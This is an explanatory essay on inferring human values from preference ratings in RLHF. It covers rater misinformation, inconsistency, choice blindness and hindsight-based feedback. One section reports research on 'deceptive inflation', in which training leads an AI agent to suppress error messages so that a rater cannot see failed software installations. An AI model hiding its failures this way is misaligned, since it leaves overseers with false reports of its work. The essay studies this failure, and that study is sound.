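The theorem is an idealisation. Developers don't draw pairs of answers evenly from a fixed list, and individual raters are inconsistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a few separate candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast number of related texts, and raters see different ones as training goes on. A real reward model is therefore unlikely to match the Borda ranking exactly. The warning about mixed pools doesn't depend on that ranking, since the 67.5% above was calculated from the Bradley–Terry formula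 for two answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Joan read both answers in full and lacked only a fact about laptops. When a chatbot carries out a task, such as searching the web or installing software, raters may also miss much of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case. They assume a single rater with fixed values who sees some observation o and gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o). If G(s) is what the course of events is really worth to her, she values what she sees at

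Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

added up over everything that might have happened. This is the calculation that gave Joan 2.4. She then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good events look to her and not how good they are.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

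Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 to the rater if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, and an installation that the agent never attempted is worth 0. A trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals an error, so she values it at −0.5. After a failure, the agent therefore scores −0.5 if it hides the error and −4 if it doesn't, although the hidden error is really worth −5 to her. Training would favour hiding errors as long as she thinks the chance that a silent log conceals one is below 80%.

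Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They compare the trained agent with the best possible agent by the rater's true values. The trained agent inflates deceptively if, on average, the rater overestimates it more than she would the best agent, and it looks better to her as a result. The definition doesn't require that the agent intend to mislead anyone.

The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent goes too far to make its good work visible. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the agent turns on a long report that the rater would prefer not to read. A rater who is too suspicious takes an empty log to mean that the agent skipped the job, so training favours the report. She then underestimates the agent less, but she is worse off because of the report.

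By the theorem, if standard training favours an agent that isn't the best, and the best agent isn't among those that training favours, then the favoured agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that how good an agent looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The favoured agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the favoured agent. That can happen only if its average overestimation is higher than the best agent's or its average underestimation is lower.

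The result assumes unlimited data and that the same events always produce the same view. It applies to agents perfectly optimised for the learned score and does not estimate how often or how badly real chatbots fail in these ways. It also depends on the rater not knowing how the agent behaves. If she knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects, her ratings would be accurate on average even if she saw nothing. Direct preference optimisation can lead to the same two failures.

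Even if a developer knew a rater's beliefs exactly, as Lang and colleagues very generously assume, the rater's choices might not reveal her values. They reveal only the average value of the events that could have produced each observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each event is, and different values can have the same average. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks each is equally likely and values what she sees at 4, both versions may be worth 4 to her, or one may be worth 10 and the other −2. No number of choices based on the log would settle which. A learning system could wrongly assign an especially high value to success with suppressed errors, and train the agent to hide errors, even if it had the rater's beliefs exactly right.

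Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. The example with the long report has none. The value of a course of events there is the sum of the values of its steps, and the same steps appear in several courses of events, which gives enough equations to work out every value. Lang and colleagues also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, though how small depends on the case.

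They tried the correction on four versions of the two examples, using a simulated rater. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The theory had predicted leftover ambiguity in one of those three, and the team attributed that success to luck. These are tiny problems with a handful of possible actions. A real rater's beliefs about everything a chatbot might have done would be impossible to write down, and the team points out that people don't have beliefs that detailed. The team suggests modelling what raters expect about the few features they care about.

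### Inferring values from an irrational agent

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater cannot see everything but, apart from random noise, reasons correctly from what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how well she reasons. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses. In their setup, the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

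The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. When a rater picks answer A, some of the explanations this allows are absurd.

- She values nothing, and picks A regardless.
- She values picking exactly what she picks, and does so perfectly.
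- She values the opposite of that, and always does what she values least.

These explanations all predict her choices just as well as the sensible one, that she wants accurate advice and is wrong about laptops. An AI system that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

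The paper's main claim is that preferring the simplest explanation, scientists' usual way of choosing among many, doesn't work here. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. No pair that reproduces a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the absurd pairs add only a line or two to a program for the behaviour, so they are among the simplest explanations available. Any sensible pair also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out in her behaviour and add almost nothing to the program's length.

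Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases has to specify how strong each one is. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their minds about it.

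The results on simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. A more practical objection is that people work out each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these *normative assumptions* can't come from observing behaviour alone.

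Reward models already rely on such an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people are more likely to pick the answer they value more, which rules out a rater who always picks what she values least. The theorem therefore shows that the developer has to supply a theory of how raters go wrong, not that reward models learn nothing about values. The usual theory, that raters make random slips, wrongly attributes Joan's preference for A to her values.

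### Summed reward and regret

Even when raters make few mistakes, a developer can misinterpret their choices by wrongly assuming what they are judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem for comparisons between short clips of behaviour, like the ones Christiano and colleagues used. The standard assumption is that people compare clips by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned during each clip.

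Two clips show a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car is already heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash, the partial return is 0 for the first clip and −1 for the second. The standard assumption therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip, in which the car is about to crash.

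Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from that point on. The car speeding towards the wall began in safety, with V at 0, and ended with V at −100, so its regret is 100. The other car began in a position where a scrape was the best available outcome. V was −1 at the start and 0 at the end, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

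They then asked whether unlimited choices would reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. They proved that choices based on regret always would, but found three situations in which choices based on partial return may not.

The first arises when people choose without randomness. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, people who compare outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Some inconsistency would help, since how often people choose one option over another can show how much more they value it.

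Partial return also fails when a task can end early, because adding the same amount to every step's reward can change the best behaviour without affecting comparisons between clips of equal length. For example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 per step should reach the goal quickly, but if 2 is added to each reward, it should avoid the goal for ever.

The last failure occurs when each clip is a single step, which is how developers usually treat a chatbot's answer. Choices based on partial return then contain no information about how much future rewards should count relative to immediate ones.

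To test whether regret or partial return better fits people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught participants a simple game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning money for reaching its destination and losing money for hitting sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices, made by 50 people, between pairs of clips. The average loss (the measure of prediction error from the first section) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When they trained agents on roughly 18 to 90 choices, regret led to near-perfect play more often than partial return did. With much more data, both methods led to near-perfect play.

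This is decent evidence that people consider where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. The regret account assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and the researchers had taught participants the rules and payoffs. They acknowledge that the assumption is weaker where people have less expertise, as in Joan's case. The regret and partial return accounts also make identical predictions when both options start from the same point, have predictable results and finish the task. Comparing two answers to the same prompt meets these conditions if the developer treats the conversation as over once the chatbot has answered, so switching accounts would then make no difference.

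Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, put the rater's own beliefs into the formula. In their account she adds the rewards she has seen to the rewards she expects to follow, rightly or wrongly. They show that an observer can still work out her goals whatever she believes about the future. This looks like a direct counterexample to the problem with Joan and Peter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the formula, which shows why the method can work. A clip's appeal is

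r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s₋₁) + V(s)

where r(s₀) to r(s₋₁) are the rewards for every state before the last, s is the last state, and V(s) is what the rater expects to follow from it. If two clips end in the same state, V(s) is the same for both and cancels out, whatever she believes. The remaining difference reflects only what she values.

When raters compare chatbot answers, their expectations about what would follow from each answer seldom cancel out. Advice to buy a battery and advice to run some tests, for example, lead to different futures, and Joan is mistaken about a difference of this kind. Raters may also be wrong about the AI system itself, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds that mistaken beliefs about what the system can do may lead to worse training.

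### What would break the tie

Choices alone can't distinguish Joan from Peter. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask each how likely they think A is to be correct. If Joan says 90%, Peter says 40%, and both value a correct A at 3, a developer can calculate that Joan values an incorrect A at −3 and Peter values it at 2.

But the answer is sensitive to errors in the reported belief. If Joan said 80% while choosing as though it were 90%, the same calculation would give a wrong A a value of 0, and the developer would predict that she'd pick A 55% of the time once she learned the true odds, when the right figure is 17%. People may well report probabilities this inaccurately. The calculation also assumes that the value of a correct A is known. Without it, even a perfectly measured belief leaves one equation with two unknowns, which is a small case of the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues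 describe.

Changing what raters know supplies the missing equation. Suppose Joan picks A 80% of the time when she thinks it is 90% likely to be right, and 17% of the time after learning that the chance is 40%. With B's worth fixed at 1, and T and F standing for the worth of a true and a false A, her choices give

0.9T + 0.1F = 2.4

0.4T + 0.6F = −0.6

and the only solution is T = 3 and F = −3.

How much the developer learns about raters' differences depends on which facts the developer provides. If Joan and Peter both learn that the battery is dead, each of them picks A 88% of the time and the developer learns nothing about how they differ. If they learn that the battery is fine, Joan picks A 2% of the time and Peter 73%. The method assumes that raters believe what they are told and that hearing it doesn't change their values. The developer can also vary raters' information by showing them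 what happened after someone followed the advice.

Raters' knowledge also varies from one question to the next. A rater who is a car mechanic will probably reject wrong diagnoses of car trouble, and a reward model trained on her choices might learn that raters prefer correct diagnoses in general. This is probably the best hope of learning informed preferences from ordinary preference data. But the model would also have to distinguish correct laptop diagnoses from wrong ones, and training adjusts it to match the choices raters made about laptops, including the mistaken ones. If most of those choices favour A, a model that learned that A is usually wrong and that raters dislike wrong answers would predict the choices less accurately.

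The remaining option is to model the error. A developer might suppose that raters overestimate how likely confident answers are to be right, measure the effect on questions with known answers, and subtract it elsewhere. The correction is worth trusting only if, on questions the developer didn't use to build it, it predicts how raters choose after they learn the facts. A model that passed this test would work well for Joan. It would predict Peter's choices too, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to him. His fondness for definite answers, even wrong ones, could be part of what he values or a bias in how he pursues something else, and both explanations fit everything he does.

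## What repeated ratings and surveys show about raters' judgements

The calculations in the previous section assumed that each rater has fixed values, and tested whether her choices could reveal them. But real raters may have no settled view of many of the answers they compare. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and two of their early findings are directly relevant to chatbot ratings.

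The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many people seemed to answer almost at random, which suggested that their answers were non-attitudes, with no stable opinion behind them. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and the pattern of answers can change dramatically when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. A rater who has to pick one of two answers can't choose "don't know".

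The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described a different kind of instability in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other a lower chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. This *preference reversal* is hard to explain if people look up a ranking they already have. Slovic later argued that people often have no such ranking and construct their preferences as they answer.

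A developer can learn something about a rater's values from a constructed preference, but nothing from a non-attitude. The considerations that came to mind when the rater constructed the preference may matter to her, but another wording or format might have brought up different ones. Some developers ask raters to choose between answers, and others ask them to score answers on a scale. If people judge answers the way they judge gambles, the two methods could rank the same answers differently, and neither ranking would better reflect what raters really prefer.

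### The same answer, scored twice

Testing for these problems requires data in which one person rates the same thing more than once, and few preference datasets include it. Ghafouri and colleagues found some repeat ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' answers out of 100.

The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. To measure similarity, they used a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept pairs whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

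That figure is less informative than it looks, because the prompt and the chatbot's answer were both identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the rest, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores. The figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports that 55% of about 44,000 pairs from PRISM were inconsistent under the same threshold.

The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted these cases into four groups.

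| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly stock reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

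The grouping is easy to understand. Nobody has strong feelings about a stock greeting, so even scores that range across the whole scale probably don't express any. The same person could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A rater who gives 47 to a reply that only repeats the question probably didn't read it.

But these 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the team picked them for their inconsistency. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries came out as non-attitudes. The researchers treat this as support for their categories, but their sorting criterion made the result almost inevitable. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude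 and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same from the outside.

There may be other explanations for the greeting. People in PRISM were choosing among answers from several chatbots, so the same reply could have looked better or worse depending on the alternatives.

Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about value judgements, but they classed only four of the 44 cases as value-laden. It does a developer little harm if the reward model learns nothing about trivial matters such as how to greet a user.

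### The same request in different words

For judgements of harm, the team used a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Li, Mire and colleagues used an AI system to write variants of requests along this range and deliberately chose many borderline ones. Participants saw only the prompts, so the data are better evidence of how people judge harm than of how they compare two answers.

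Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold for matching prompts to 0.7. This gave them seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 pairs of scores. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 pairs (35.7%).

This headline figure combines inconsistent ratings of equivalent requests with reasonable differences in ratings of unequal ones. The researchers judged that only three of the seven pairs made equivalent requests, and that one prompt was worse in each of the other four. Two prompts can be represented by very similar lists of numbers without meaning the same thing. For example, one prompt asked how a school records students' grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about them. A careful rater should score these differently. The appendix's breakdown implies that in about 106 of the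 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and 16.7% of their paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But only one researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and that judgement is debatable. One pair combined a question about what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold with one about where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though both are harmless.

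The averages for these pairs are more revealing than the percentages, because they show what happens when a developer pools many raters.

| Pair | Raters more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

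About as many people were inconsistent about the app as about the reactor. Their inconsistencies about the app cancelled out, so the averages barely differed, whereas the average of about 90 people's scores for the reactor changed by 15 points depending on the wording. Adding more raters would fix the kind of instability seen with the app, but for the reactor it would only give a more precise estimate of the wording's effect.

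### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer dropped the least consistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

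People with below-median ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the others' scores. The team also simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives different numbers. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure matches these results only if one adds the two counts together, but no developer would apply both filters at once.

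PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests on the same theme by design. Someone who gives a high score to anything that mentions self-harm will therefore look very consistent, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a dangerous one will have scattered scores. So the consistency filter may partly select people who judge by topic, which could help explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

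The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. They found that age, politics, education and other traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't avoid inconsistent ratings by choosing raters based on these traits.

### Could a better noise model cope?

Machine learning researchers already have methods for noisy data, such as estimating a separate error rate for each rater or modelling some items as harder to judge than others. Perhaps inconsistent ratings only call for a richer version of the Bradley–Terry model.

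Random answers from raters make a reward model less confident about which of two answers is better, but they don't mislead it about the order. Suppose 70% of raters have a view about answers A and B and choose A 80% of the time, while the other 30% have no view and toss a coin. A then wins 71% of comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is 0.90, down from 1.39 if every rater had a view, but A still scores higher, in line with the majority of choices by raters who have a view.

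Now suppose the raters without a view always pick the longer answer, which is B. A's share drops to 56%. If such raters made up 40% of the pool, B would win, even though everyone with an opinion leaned towards A. So it matters whether raters without a preference choose based on something irrelevant, such as length.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that adding parameters to one noise model isn't enough, because different kinds of response need different treatment. They say developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, and ask a better question where people are constructing a preference. They also argue that the noise isn't symmetrical, because inconsistent raters judged prompts less harmful than consistent raters did.

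The second argument relies on the doubtful measure of consistency, but the reactor prompts support the same conclusion without it. If enough people rated both wordings, a richer model could estimate the 15-point effect, but the developer still couldn't learn from it whether the right score was 80, 65 or something else. Someone would have to decide which wording gave people a better understanding of the danger.

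Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, and it surely accounts for some of them. The researchers attribute the inconsistent ratings of replies that merely repeated the user's message to inattention. But they point out that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices by secretly swapping them. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

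One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second answer for "specific and accurate information".

The method comes from *choice blindness* experiments, in which people defended choices they hadn't made about faces or moral opinions. The results are good evidence that raters' explanations can be unreliable, which matters for developers who ask for reasons to check labels. They are weaker evidence that the original choices didn't reflect real preferences, because participants saw only one answer on the second page and had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked. Some explanations matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness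 of the manipulation. Others may have noticed without saying so.

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by training models on Anthropic's 2022 data with some of the choices randomly flipped. With 10% flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell much faster. For a small model, the gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when 33% were.

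Flipping 30% of the labels nearly eliminated the gap when the flipped labels belonged to the pairs that were hardest for a reward model to separate, but left it largely intact when they belonged to the easiest pairs. Raters are also likely to be least sure about the hardest pairs.

In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks, and by its scores, a model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than random picking. But that model's own scores for its picks rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. This test measures agreement with the original labels, not whether those labels were right.

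### Why raters disagree with each other

Researchers can also learn about raters by asking several people to compare the same pair of answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two such datasets: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Leaving aside slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

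The researchers read samples of these cases and listed ten possible causes, allowing several to apply at once.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
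| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Researchers who examined disagreements between raters conclude that most reflect individual preferences and not error. Three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of disagreement in the same examples and agreed moderately well. But they were inferring those causes from the texts. If an answer is long and contains a subtle mistake, a reader can't tell whether a rater rejected it for its length or because she spotted the mistake.

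More importantly, this method can only find causes of disagreement. If all four raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, they will agree on the wrong answer and the pair won't appear in the sample. The shares in the table therefore can't show how often false beliefs affect ratings.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues tested whether raters' traits explained their harm scores. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to give higher scores, while more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These effects were real but too small for someone's demographics to be much help in predicting how she'll judge a particular request. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

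Ordinary reward models reflect disagreement among raters poorly. In principle, two answers that split raters evenly should get nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind of reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, after combining the raters' scores for each answer. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Models trained on every rater's label separately, including Bradley–Terry models, also failed to distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that give each answer a range of scores, as did Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose work on hidden differences appears in the previous section.

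Training only on comparisons where raters agree may not produce the best reward model. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement, drawn from comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected in 2020. The model trained on the set with a spread of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on new comparisons, ahead of the model trained on the set with the highest agreement.

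The models ranked differently on how well their scores matched experts' ratings of other summaries. On factual consistency, meaning whether a summary matches its source, the model trained on high-agreement comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts. The model that best predicted raters' choices had a correlation of only 0.35, although it did better on relevance and coherence. Each result comes from a single model trained on a small sample and tested on a different kind of text, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they illustrate how a developer could make a reward model better at predicting raters' choices but worse at detecting false statements.

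Gooding and Mansoor also note that researchers on the original summarisation project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed comparisons. Some may have overlooked things that their colleagues pointed out, which would make the later judgements better informed. They may also have given way to one another. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

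### Length and confidence

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters favour longer answers overall, and their own results show that individuals differ a great deal in how much detail they want. A longer answer may contain more useful information. But length is easy to see, while accuracy can take work to check, so a rater in a hurry may judge accuracy by length.

A reward model can also learn to rely on length when the labels are poor. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped. The flipped set contained no information about which answer was better, but longer answers still tended to score higher.

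A confident tone can affect how accurate people judge an answer to be. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had chatbots write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. This is worse than a preference for confident prose. If a confident tone hides mistakes, it will affect accuracy ratings even when developers ask about accuracy and style separately, as Coyne recommends.

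These experiments used older chatbots, whose mistakes were often more obvious than those of current ones. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the chatbot's quality, and it is consistent with how Anthropic's 2022 reward model favored a fluent but false account of American elections.

### What people say they want

Even if raters' choices sometimes reward confident mistakes, people may still regard accuracy as important. PRISM's organisers asked every participant to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by a category that combined helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%.

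The people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without saying more. Among those who elaborated, some wanted the chatbot to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and objected to political correctness or censorship. An answer that reports the expert consensus on a controversial topic could satisfy one of these people but seem evasive to another.

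People disagreed about other qualities, such as how human the chatbot should seem. About 15% mentioned this, and of these, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% didn't. Many people also attached conditions, such as avoiding a behaviour unless the user asks for it. People can't express a condition like that by choosing between two finished answers.

These percentages are rough. Two people independently coded a sample of the replies, and their agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The replies averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, so 49% may understate the share of people who care about it. The replies are also expressed preferences and have the same weaknesses as other survey answers.

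Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked 50 of the participants' conversations. Twelve contained answers that made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that people who want truthful chatbots may be unknowingly training them to be less truthful. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and the researchers don't report whether these two users were among those who had asked for truth. But the cases show how someone's choice could fail by her own standard.

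Two other users in the sample judged the chatbot on very different grounds. One was an expert on Italian comics, who questioned it until it made something up. The other asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda.

### Consistent and misinformed

Like the rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds, the user who distrusted the replies about vaccines would probably pass a consistency test. The comics expert might pass too, so the test can't distinguish the expert from that user.

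Selecting raters for consistency could even remove the better-informed ones. For example, two answers might recommend different treatments for back pain. Of 100 raters, 75 know the evidence, which slightly favours B, and choose B 70% of the time. The other 25 believe a popular myth and choose A 95% of the time. B wins about 54% of all comparisons. When asked twice, the informed raters repeat their choice less than 60% of the time, because they see merit in both answers, while the other 25 repeat theirs about 90% of the time. A developer who kept only raters who repeat their choice at least 80% of the time would keep only those 25, and A would win 95% of comparisons.

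## Experiments that give raters more information or ask them differently

Raters who believe a myth about back pain will answer consistently every time they are tested, so a consistency test can't reveal the false belief. To find out whether a choice depends on a false belief, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the choice changes too. Some teams have done this by showing raters what happened after someone followed the AI system's advice, or by changing what raters think the system can do. Others kept the information the same and changed how raters made their choices. These experiments come closest to measuring the gap between expressed and informed preferences directly, but the interventions they use to correct raters' judgement can also distort it.

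### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Joan, the rater who compared two answers about a dead laptop, had to guess what would follow from each. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the worth she arrives at this way the *foresight value* of an answer. The *hindsight value* keeps her values but takes the probabilities from a separate model of the world. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

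hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

added up over every state s the world might be in. U(s) is what following the answer is worth to the rater in that state, b(s) is the probability she gives that state after reading the answer, and w(s) is the probability from the separate model. Joan thinks the battery is 90% likely to be dead, so the advice to buy a new one has a foresight value of 2.4. If the separate model has the right figure of 40%, the hindsight value is −0.6.

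A chatbot can raise b(s) by sounding confident, so training on foresight rewards answers that raise people's hopes, including false hopes. The chatbot can't affect w(s) as long as the separate model never sees the conversation.

Raters also need to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that as a rater sees more steps of what followed, her choices approach the ones she would make if she saw all the consequences. After N steps, the part she hasn't seen can change the difference between two answers by at most

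γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the most and least she can gain in one step, and γ is how much a step counts relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9 and the range is 1, this limit is 9 when she sees nothing beyond the conversation, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that she sees real outcomes and makes only random errors.

The team tested the idea in a simulated shop, where a customer asks a chatbot about three products. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the table of features. The customer then buys one product or none, and the researchers score the decision by its *true utility*:

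- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- for a product that does, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

To produce training data, the researchers had Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B play a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores and chose the store with the better service. For ordinary training, the model chose based on the conversations alone, while for hindsight training it was first told whether the product it had picked met the requirement. The researchers then trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons. The table gives results for one of these, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to the scale used for true utility, which has a maximum of 1.

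| Training method | When the customer chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

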